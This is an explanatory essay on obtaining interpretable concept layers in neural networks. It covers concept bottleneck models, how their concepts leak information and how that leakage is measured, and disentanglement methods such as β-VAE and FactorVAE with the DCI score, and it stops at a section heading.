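# Sparse and Disentangled Representations as a Way to Interpretable Concepts in Neural Networks

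## Three ways to obtain a layer of concepts, and three meanings of faithfulness

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird species, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights that connect the layers, and nobody chooses what the numbers in the intermediate layers represent. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent, or to build networks whose numbers represent something a person would recognise. One common aim is a layer of concepts, an intermediate layer in which each number represents one property that a person can recognise and name, such as "striped" or "red wing".

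Concepts are appealing because older explanations, which only point at parts of the input, are too ambiguous. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe a classifier that tags a picture of a red sports car as "positive". A map of the influential pixels covers the car but does not show whether the classifier reacted to a car, to something red or to something sporty, so it cannot be used to predict what the classifier will do with a red lorry.

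The best-known way to get a layer of concepts is to train the network on concept labels provided by people. Two alternatives, disentanglement and sparsity, don't need these labels. A disentangled representation describes each input with numbers that vary independently of one another. A sparse representation uses a very large set of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero for any given input.

### Activations, latents and directions

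In a network that identifies the species of bird in a photograph, each unit, or neuron, in a layer outputs one number per photograph, called the neuron's activation. A layer of 500 neurons outputs 500 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction in that space as a weighted combination of neurons, for example with a weight of 1 on neuron 12, 2 on neuron 80, and a small negative weight on neuron 301. To measure how far a photograph lies along the direction, one multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight and adds the results. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. "Latent" is the general word for one coordinate of a learned intermediate representation, whether it is a neuron's activation, a measurement along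 a direction, or the output of a second model trained for the purpose.

The idea that directions can carry meaning is old. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an influential study of how networks pack information into their layers, cites the standard example from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". Researchers found similar arithmetic in image generators.

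### Are single neurons really so hard to name?

Researchers look for directions that represent concepts because not every neuron stands for a single one. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle property, they generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bonnets, with no common feature. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes another in the same classifier that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one that responds to both donuts and carrots. When an explanation lists such a neuron as active, the reader can't tell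 which concept activated it.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than the layer has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. If this is correct, the directions should be named rather than the neurons. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats superposition only as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in a layer that has enough neurons for every concept.

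People find learned directions easier to interpret than individual neurons, at least in some networks. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments with 481 participants on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants saw the images that most strongly activate a neuron or a learned direction, and had to spot the common pattern and recognise it in new images. They did better with learned directions than with neurons throughout, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

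Cammarata, who had helped make the case against neurons, challenged it in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that the jumble in InceptionV1's late layers came from ordinary architectural faults and weak tools. With later architectural improvements, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, by a preliminary estimate, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. A companion study of a related model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that a judge model given a short description of a neuron can distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because even a description as loose as "something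 about American states" would pass against most random text. The study also grants that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" both times. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not rule out a neuron contributing different concepts on different occasions.

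Even if neurons can be named, there may be too many to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models must keep at each token (a word or piece of a word) for their predictions to stay almost the same. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. No one has independently tested the 90% estimate yet. Neurons in the late layers of older image classifiers are hard to name, but that is no longer a safe assumption about networks in general. Most methods that look for concepts along directions were developed when that assumption was widely accepted.

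### Three routes for one bird classifier

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a standard dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They resized one layer of an ordinary image classifier to 112 neurons and trained each neuron to match the labels for one attribute. A final layer computes the species from only those 112 scores. This kind of model, called a concept bottleneck model, needs labels for every concept during training but no concept labels afterwards.

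Disentanglement starts from the factors of variation that help generate each photograph, such as the bird's colouring, its pose, the light and the background. A representation is disentangled if each latent responds to at most one of these factors. Marconato and colleagues state the test in causal terms. If one factor is held fixed while all the others are forcibly changed, the latent that tracks the fixed factor should not change. Factors can pass this test and still be correlated in the data. Ducks mostly appear on water, but one could put a duck on a lawn without altering its bill. This route needs a generative model, which describes how the factors produce the picture, but it does not need the factors' names. Someone names them at the end by watching what changes in the picture when a latent changes.

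The sparse route starts with a bird classifier that was trained without concepts. Researchers record a layer's activations on many photographs, then train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. The dictionary has far more directions than the layer has dimensions. A photograph of a red-winged blackbird might activate "black plumage", "red patch" and "reeds", with thousands of other entries at zero. A feature is a dictionary direction together with the latent that measures how strongly it is active. Researchers again name the features last, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one most.

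Barez and colleagues distinguish bottlenecks, which use semantic constraints to fix what the latents mean, from sparse designs, which use structural constraints to fix only how the latents behave. Disentanglement is also a structural constraint. Relying on a structural constraint means assuming that the properties people recognise are also the ones that vary independently, or the ones of which only a few are present at a time. Marconato and colleagues are sceptical of this assumption. They call the link between sparse activation and interpretability unclear, and point to models trained on such heuristics whose "concepts" activate on parts of an image with no obvious meaning.

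### Why do without labels?

The plainest reason is that concept labels are expensive. Labelling the bird photographs in full takes about 1.3 million yes-or-no judgements, and the judgements are noisy. Koh and colleagues cleaned them up by majority vote within each species, so if annotators marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow got that label. The vote removes annotation errors, but the labels then describe the species rather than the individual photograph, and a crow is labelled black-winged even when its wings are out of sight. Their other data set, of 36,369 knee x-rays, uses ten clinical concepts that radiologists had to grade.

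A list of concepts can also be too short. If the attributes omit a feature that distinguishes two species, the bottleneck has no legitimate way to pass it on, and accuracy falls. Barez and colleagues note that newer variants recover the accuracy by letting extra, uninterpretable information through, which partly defeats the bottleneck's purpose. No single list suits everyone, either. Marconato and colleagues observe that "intraepithelial" may be indispensable in an explanation to a doctor but gibberish to the patient.

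The most interesting reason is discovery. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. These "high-low frequency detectors" seem to help find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Many photographs of birds have such backgrounds, but no birder would have included these detectors in a list of attributes. Olah and colleagues found them by inspecting neurons by hand, so the discovery shows that unlisted concepts exist, but not that either label-free method will find them. Barez and colleagues think discovery matters most for safety, where the worrying failures are the ones nobody thought to list. They also extend the word "concept" to reusable units of information that people have no words for. A label-free method might find those too, but the naming step could not name them.

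### Explaining a network, or building a readable one

*Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) adopts Cynthia Rudin's distinction between interpretable models, which are constrained by design so that people can follow them, and explanation methods, which are applied after training to account for a model that people cannot follow. A concept bottleneck is interpretable by construction. A model with disentangled latents usually is too, because the training objective shapes the latents from the start. A sparse autoencoder explains a network that already exists, although one can also train a network to be sparse from the start.

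An after-the-fact account of a network can be wrong, or can involve searching for concepts that are not there. Koh and colleagues used simple linear read-outs to predict the 112 bird attributes from an ordinary classifier's activations. They got 9.3% of the attributes wrong on average, against 3.1 to 3.4% for the bottlenecks, because the ordinary classifier had not learned the attributes in a form that linear read-outs could recover as accurately. A model that is interpretable by construction avoids this problem, but it is a different model. Training a bottleneck does not explain why an existing bird classifier confuses crows with ravens.

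### Three senses of faithfulness

Marcinkevičs and Vogt call an explanation unfaithful when it does not reflect the inner workings of the model. In the bird example, this definition covers three requirements, and a method can meet one while failing another.

**Faithfulness to the output** is the degree to which the parts of an explanation, combined in the way the user sees, reproduce the model's outputs. The bird bottleneck is completely faithful in this sense, because its species scores are weighted sums of the 112 concept scores. Anyone with the concept scores and the weights could compute the same species prediction. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations only approximately, so researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the network and measure how much worse its predictions get.

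**Faithfulness to the name** is the degree to which a latent encodes what its name describes and nothing else. Exact arithmetic does not guarantee it. Suppose that a score above 0.5 counts as "black wings", and that the trained bottleneck gives crows 0.9 and blackbirds 0.7. Both scores are correct, but the final layer can use the difference between them to tell crows from blackbirds, even though the label refers only to wings. This problem, called leakage, does not show up when the scores are checked against the annotations, because every answer is right. Marconato and colleagues therefore consider concept accuracy an insufficient measure of a concept's quality.

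**Faithfulness to the computation** is the degree to which the concepts are the variables that the network computes with. Researchers test it by intervention, setting a latent to a chosen value and observing how the output changes. A sparse feature might be active on every red wing and on nothing else, which makes "red wing" a perfect name, but switching it off might leave every species score unchanged because the later layers rely on the shape of the bill. Barez and colleagues warn that many features extracted by sparse autoencoders may be non-causal or illusory. Conversely, the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 is by definition a working part of the network, but no single name fits it.

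Intervening on a bottleneck always has a clear meaning because the final prediction depends only on the concept scores. But the concept layer doesn't show how the model computes those scores. The bird model of Koh and colleagues, for example, uses a large conventional network to compute 112 scores from the pixels before it predicts the species.

None of the three senses of faithfulness concerns the world outside the model. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that grades arthritis partly by swelling, which accompanies the disease but does not cause it. Correcting the model's swelling score could make its grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling in the patient's knee would not treat the arthritis.

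## How concept bottleneck models work and why their concepts leak

A concept bottleneck model is the natural standard for judging label-free methods because its designers choose the concepts and train the network on correct labels for them. Even so, the trained concepts often carry information that their names do not cover, and researchers disagree about whether that is always a fault.

### From input to concepts to output

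A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, takes an input x, such as a knee x-ray, and computes a list of concept scores, ĉ. The second, f, takes only those scores and computes an output ŷ, such as an arthritis grade, so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)). The model is trained to reduce two losses, or measures of error. The concept loss compares the scores ĉ with the concept labels c that people supplied, and the task loss compares the output ŷ with the correct output y.

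Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining these losses. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels while f learns to predict the output from the true labels, and the designers connect the two only afterwards. In sequential training, g learns first in the same way, but f then learns from the scores g produces, including its mistakes. Joint training adjusts g and f together to minimise the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a number the designer picks. A large λ forces the scores to match the labels closely. As λ approaches zero, the labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle.

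On the bird photographs, the independent and sequential models misidentified about 24% of the birds, the joint model 19.9%, and an ordinary classifier 17.5%. On the knee x-rays, all three bottleneck models were about as accurate as the ordinary model. The joint model did better on birds than the other two bottleneck models because joint training can adjust the concept scores to suit the task, but these adjustments can also make the scores less accurate measures of the concepts they are named after.

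### Correcting a concept by hand

The main practical advantage of a bottleneck is that an expert can correct its concept scores while the model is in use. Suppose, for simplicity, that f computes the arthritis grade as 0.8 times the narrowing of the joint space plus 0.5 times the severity of bone spurs. For one x-ray, g gives narrowing a score of 1 and spurs a score of 2, so the grade is 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and sets the spur score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.8. The same arithmetic helps explain the original grade, since the model would have graded this knee one point lower without the spur.

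Koh and colleagues simulated such an expert by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the average error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Corrections were more awkward in the sequential and joint bird models, where f takes raw scores with no fixed range, so no particular number means "yes". They used a score near the top of the range seen in training for "yes" and one near the bottom for "no", and it took several corrections to produce a large gain. The simulated birder also never makes a mistake, which makes the results look better than they would with a real one.

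The training method affects how well corrections work. The independent knee model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but the most accurate once all ten concepts were set to their true values, because its f had been trained on true values. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the same trade-off for joint training, which improves initial accuracy but makes interventions less effective. In one joint knee model with a very small λ, inserting the true concepts made the predicted grades slightly less accurate, so its f must have been using information in the scores other than the concepts themselves.

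### What counts as leakage

That "something else" has a precise definition in terms of mutual information. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much uncertainty about B disappears once one knows A. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Write Cᵢ for the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the model's score for it, and Y for the correct output. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the two forms of leakage as inequalities:

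- Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The score for one concept gives more information about another concept than the true label would.
- Leakage about the task: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The score gives more information about the output than the true label would.

The crow and the blackbird from the previous section, which scored 0.9 and 0.7 for black wings, illustrate both. We add two pale-winged species and assume that all four are equally common.

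| Species | Black wings (label) | Yellow bill (label) | Score for "black wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Blackbird | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Gull | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Dove | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is perfect. Identifying one of four species takes 2 bits. The true wing label supplies 1 bit, because it halves the candidates. The score supplies 1.5 bits on average, because it identifies crows and blackbirds completely and halves the candidates for the rest. The extra half bit is leakage about the task. There is also leakage between concepts, because the score gives half a bit about the bill by determining its color for crows and blackbirds. The true wing label gives no information about the bill, since one species in each pair has a yellow one.

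A final layer can use this difference in scores to tell the birds apart. Suppose it computes 10 × score − 8 and answers crow if the result is positive and blackbird if it is negative. The crow's score of 0.9 gives +1 and the blackbird's 0.7 gives −1, so both answers are right. Now a birder correctly confirms that the blackbird has black wings by setting its score to 1. The result becomes +2, and the model wrongly changes its answer to crow.

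### Do real bottlenecks leak?

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reduced the knee bottleneck to one concept at a time. A model given only the true value of the tenth concept had an average error of 0.80. A jointly trained model with a single score for that concept had an error of 0.44, close to the 0.42 it had with all ten concepts. The joint model's score must therefore have contained much more information than its estimate of the concept.

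Separate training appeared to leak much less. The sequential and independent models had errors of 0.75 and 0.79 on that concept, close to what the true value allows. But the sequential models still did slightly better than the true concept in nine cases out of ten.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that this small advantage can become a large one. They trained a bottleneck model to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contained no fours or fives. The true concept labels were always "no", so a model that relied on them would be right 50% of the time. The researchers trained the concept part first, without using the odd and even labels, and then trained a second network to classify the digits from its scores. The second network was right 69%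 of the time.

The extra information comes from the classifier's soft score, a number between 0 and 1 rather than a plain yes or no. The score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it may get a slightly higher score even when both scores are close to zero. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" score correlated strongly (−0.72) with the main direction in which the images vary, and that a classifier using only this direction could tell odd from even 86% of the time. Nobody had trained the scores to carry this information. *GlanceNets* (2022) uses a variant of this test to compare bottlenecks with disentangled models.

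Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 removes most of the opportunity for leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, treat such bottlenecks as free of leakage by construction, provided that their two parts also learn separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident. In their digit data, the answers to even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no questions contained a surprising amount of information about the images.

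Leakage is more likely when the list of concepts is too short. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the output is "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts are present, but the bottleneck has scores for only two of them. Those two disagree half the time, and a model that knows only those two then has to guess, because the answer depends on the missing concept. Its best possible AUC (the probability of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case) is 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because it had stored the third concept in the scores for the other two. Adding an extra, unlabelled score did not fix this, because the model did not reliably store the missing concept there.

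### The wrong part of the bird

Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a number inside a network. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports the same mismatch for other bottlenecks, where the bird's eye often seemed to matter for several concepts.

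This fault differs from leakage as the inequalities define it. A wing score could match its label exactly, carry no extra information, and still be computed from the shape of the bill. The majority vote within each species gives every crow the same wing label, so anything that identifies a crow also predicts its wing label. This probably explains why the independently trained models, whose training did not reward encoding task information in the concept scores, produced equally diffuse maps.

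The saliency maps are weak evidence on their own, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models. A test by Koh and colleagues is more favourable to the concepts. They pasted images of each bird species onto one kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary classifier misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50%. The bottleneck models relied less on the background, even if their scores for wing concepts also depended on other parts of the image.

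### Measuring leakage

Since a leaky concept can have perfect accuracy, several groups proposed direct measures of leakage in 2025. Parisini and colleagues base their first measure on the inequality about the task. They subtract I(Cᵢ; Y) from I(Ĉᵢ; Y), divide by the total uncertainty about the output, and set negative results to zero. For the wing score in the table above, this gives (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25. Their second measure covers leakage between concepts, but it compares the model's scores with one another, not with other concepts' true labels as the corresponding inequality does.

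To check these measures, Parisini and colleagues replaced all of a model's concept scores with true labels and recorded how far its accuracy then fell short of that of a final layer trained on true labels. Across eight data settings, the correlation between this shortfall and the task-leakage score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was 0.72 on the birds. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to this shortfall. Two models that differed only in λ both had perfect concept and task accuracy on images of simple 3D shapes, but with the true labels inserted, the model with the larger λ had no shortfall, while the other fell short by 67 percentage points.

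Parisini and colleagues then used the scores to look for causes of leakage. A small λ and score formats that can hold much more than a yes or no both increase it. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and a final layer too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. The second result is a problem because designers often choose a simple final layer to make the model easier to read.

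In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) measure leakage across the whole bottleneck as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that the concept scores add about the output once all the true concept labels are known. They estimate it by training one classifier to predict the output from the labels alone and another to predict it from both labels and scores, then comparing their errors. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as expected, but a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

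One approach can detect leakage where the other detects none. In the table of four birds, the wing and bill labels together identify every species, so the scores add no information about the species and the measure from Makonnen and colleagues is zero. The wing score still gets 0.25 on the measure from Parisini and colleagues, because it carries more information than the wing label does. A zero on the first measure therefore does not mean that each score represents only the concept it is named after.

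Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) use a more practical test for leakage in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* They rank the concepts from least to most correlated with the output, then predict the output from the first concept, the first two, and so on, once with true labels and once with the model's scores. If the scores predict the output better than the labels do, especially early in the ranking, they leak. They applied this and other tests to bottlenecks whose concept labels came from AI models instead of people, and found that concept accuracy did not reliably indicate concept quality. They also noted that it is unclear whether one should always avoid leakage.

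### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga expands that doubt into an argument. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, meaning that the input contains information about the output that the concept labels lack (I(Y; X | C) > 0 in the notation above). A strict bottleneck blocks this information and so loses accuracy. A model can then be accurate only if some of that information leaks to the final layer by another path.

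He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency requires the leaked part of the representation to hold the information about the output that the concept labels lack. Localisation requires the information about each concept to sit in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage both, he adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong outputs when the true concept labels replace the scores. The final layer is therefore trained on corrected concepts while the leaked information remains available.

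His main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. He compares a strict, independently trained bottleneck with a hybrid that has the same 22 concept scores plus 500 activations that no label constrains. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, and the strict model 47.6%. The hybrid predicted the 22 concepts almost as well, with an average AUC of 93.7% compared with 93.9%. It also responded to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the strict model was with all 22 concepts corrected.

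This result depends on the extra training term. Without it, large hybrids and some other leaky models improved little or not at all when they received true concepts from the short list, though they did improve with the full list of 112. Overwriting a score can also destroy information that leaked into it. On a set of animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, some joint bottlenecks trained with the new term started out more accurate than the strict model, then lost accuracy as their scores were corrected. The hybrid avoids this because its 500 extra activations are not overwritten.

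Espinosa Zarlenga also asked whether the hybrid uses the concepts as a strict bottleneck does. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the final layer. On average, the hybrid and the strict bottleneck shared 4.31 of the five, compared with 4.45 for two strict models trained from different random starting points and 2.01 for a hybrid without the extra term. The match is close, especially since the hybrid has 522 inputs. But the 500 or so smaller weights could still have a large combined effect, which may explain the 26-point gain in accuracy.

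Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, propose a more direct check for models with such side channels. They replace one image's concept scores with another's. If accuracy hardly changes, the model was not relying on the concepts. They then do the same with the unlabelled activations.

### Which faithfulness?

Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from incomplete concept lists. They argue that designers who cannot obtain the missing concepts should accept that the task does not suit a concept-based model. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the model's grade score also encodes information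 about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade unknowingly changes that information too.

This argument concerns faithfulness to the name, because the score for tumour grade no longer represents tumour grade alone. The hybrid's concept AUC does not settle this, since AUC measures whether a score ranks the cases correctly, not what else the score contains. Espinosa Zarlenga cares more about accuracy and what happens when someone changes a concept. Those priorities are closest to faithfulness to the computation, since his training term makes the final layer respond to the concepts.

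The hybrid gives up faithfulness to the output, because nobody can reconstruct its species prediction from the 22 scores it displays. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. The second point seems wrong in this sense of faithfulness, because anyone with the strict model's 22 scores and its weights can reproduce every one of its predictions, even though they are often incorrect.

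### Correcting only some of the concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's training term concerns the case in which an expert corrects every concept, but few experts will check 50 or 100 of them. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, examine what happens when an expert corrects only some concepts. They call a correction harmful if it increases the model's average task loss.

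They first proved, with a small example, that the two conditions for benign leakage do not prevent harm. The example has one known concept C and one missing concept U, each equal to 0 or 1. The correct output is C + bU, where b is a large number such as 10. The model predicts C, sometimes wrongly. Its side channel stores a 1 if U differs from the *predicted* value of C and a 0 if they are equal. The final layer recovers U by comparing the side channel with the concept score.

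Suppose that C and U are both 1, so the correct output is 11. The model wrongly predicts C = 0. U differs from that prediction, so the side channel holds a 1, and the final layer correctly recovers U = 1. The output is 0 + 10 = 10, which is off by only 1. Now an expert corrects C to 1. The side channel still holds a 1, which now indicates that U differs from the corrected value, so the final layer computes U = 0. The output becomes 1 + 0 = 1, and the error grows from 1 to 10. Localisation holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely if the model's mistakes are rare enough. Increasing b can make the harm arbitrarily large.

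Verghese and colleagues then trained hybrids on the bird photographs with 80 lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Espinosa Zarlenga's term worked as intended once all 50 concepts were correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model performed worse at some point than it had with no corrections. Adding a training term that penalises any single correction that increases the loss reduced this share to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

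The harm was common but small. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone, the average loss rose at most 0.0054 above its starting level, and adding the further term reduced that to 0.0004. But these are averages over all the test photographs, so the errors on individual birds could be larger, which matters because an expert corrects one case at a time.

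## Disentanglement: learning latents that vary independently

Concept bottlenecks leak even when they learn from correct labels. Instead of using labels, disentanglement methods require the latents to vary independently across the data. The first results on simple images looked excellent, but a 2018 theorem showed that independence alone cannot identify the right latents. Researchers have since looked for additional assumptions that can.

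### The variational autoencoder

Most disentanglement methods modify the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image x into a short list of latents z, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from that list. In a VAE, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each latent, and the decoder receives a random sample from the bell curve they define. After training, people usually read only the means.

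Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added a single number, β, to the training objective. For each image, training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures reconstruction. p(x|z) is the probability the decoder gives to the original image, and E averages its logarithm over the encoder's random draws. The second term penalizes the difference between q(z|x), the encoder's bell curves for this image, and p(z), a fixed reference distribution called the prior, in which every latent independently has mean 0 and spread 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures this difference. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

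For a single latent, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). An encoder that outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has zero penalty, but the latent is then pure noise. An output of μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, which places the image precisely and far from the average, has a penalty of about 3.8. Training therefore puts information into a latent only where this reduces the reconstruction error by more than β times the penalty.

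### What raising β does

A larger β reduces how much information the latents can carry. Higgins and colleagues expected the most efficient code to give each independent factor of variation its own latent. They tested this on 737,280 drawings, one for every combination of three shapes, 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations. To score a model, they paired drawings that shared one factor and varied in the rest, then trained a simple classifier to identify the shared factor from the differences between the latents. The ordinary VAE scored 61.6%, and a model with β = 4 scored 99.2%.

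That score can overstate disentanglement. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) shows a β-VAE that scores 100% on a version of the test without the shape factor, even though its latents capture only position and size, not rotation. When every other factor has a latent, the classifier can identify the remaining one by elimination.

Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement improves as β increases, then gets worse. When β is too high, the latents have too little capacity for all the factors, so the model has to combine several of them in the same latents. Reconstructions also get blurrier, and factors that change only a few pixels can disappear. This is a problem for anyone who wants to extract concepts from the latents, because a detail as small as the colour of a bird's eye might distinguish one species from another.

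Trained on photographs of celebrities, the β-VAE learned latents for skin colour and image saturation, which nobody had labelled. Another latent ran from an elderly man to a younger woman, combining age and gender, which most people would name separately. This may be because age and gender are correlated in celebrity photographs, and latents that have to be independent cannot track two correlated factors separately. Kim and Mnih concede that their definition of disentanglement, which allows no correlation between factors, suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

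### Penalising only the dependence between latents

The blurring has a specific cause. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the penalty, averaged over all the images, into three parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The first part is the mutual information between the image and its latents. The last keeps each latent's overall distribution close to its bell-shaped prior. The middle part, the total correlation, is KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)), where q(z) is the distribution of the latents over the whole dataset and the product is what that distribution would be if the latents were independent. For two latents that are each 0 or 1 equally often, the total correlation is 1 bit if they always agree and zero if they are independent.

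Raising β increases the weight of all three parts, but only the total correlation measures dependence between latents. Penalising the mutual information removes detail that the decoder needs. Kim and Mnih therefore left β at 1 and added a separate penalty on the total correlation, a method they call FactorVAE. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE has an equivalent objective.

The total correlation depends on the whole dataset and takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so the two methods estimate it in different ways. FactorVAE trains another network to distinguish real lists of latents from shuffled lists, in which each value comes from a different image. If the network cannot tell them apart, the latents are close to independent. β-TCVAE uses a weighted estimate from each small batch of images and needs no extra network. Both methods gave more disentanglement than a β-VAE for the same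 loss of model quality. Chen and colleagues also removed the penalty on mutual information, which made no significant difference and suggests that the total correlation is the part that matters.

A low total correlation is not enough by itself. Kim and Mnih point out that an encoder can reach a total correlation of zero by ignoring the image and outputting pure noise.

### The DCI score

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed a more informative way to score a model when the true factors are known. They train a predictor for each factor on all the latents and record how important each latent is to each prediction. They then score the model for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, so the method is usually called DCI.

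The disentanglement score asks whether a latent matters to only one factor. Divide the latent's importances by their sum, so that they become shares P₁ to P_K for the K factors. The score is 1 minus the entropy of these shares, with logarithms to base K:

D = 1 + Σₖ Pₖ log_K Pₖ.

Suppose that drawings of birds vary in size and brightness, so K = 2. A latent with shares of 0.9 for size and 0.1 for brightness has an entropy of 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469, so it scores about 0.53. Even a one-tenth share for a second factor therefore lowers a latent's score from 1 to almost half. A latent with shares of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 1 and scores 0. The model's overall score is the average of its latents' scores, weighted by each latent's total importance. If these two latents are equally important, the overall score is about 0.27.

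Completeness applies the same formula in the other direction and measures whether one latent is enough for each factor. It can be low for good reasons. For example, an angle lies on a circle, and the best β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues represented rotation with two latents that resembled the angle's sine and cosine. Informativeness is the error of the predictions.

On 200,000 synthetic images of a teapot with five factors, Eastwood and Williams found almost no difference between the ordinary VAE and a β-VAE. With linear predictors, the VAE had a disentanglement score of 0.67 and the β-VAE 0.66. With random forests, which are more flexible, the scores were 0.86 and 0.90. The choice of predictor affected the result much more than β did. The gap on the drawings was much larger, at nearly 40 points, although both the data and the score were different.

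Eastwood and Williams warn that the disentanglement score is not valid if the data determine the latents only up to a rotation, because the score then depends on which rotation training happened to produce.

### Why independence is not enough

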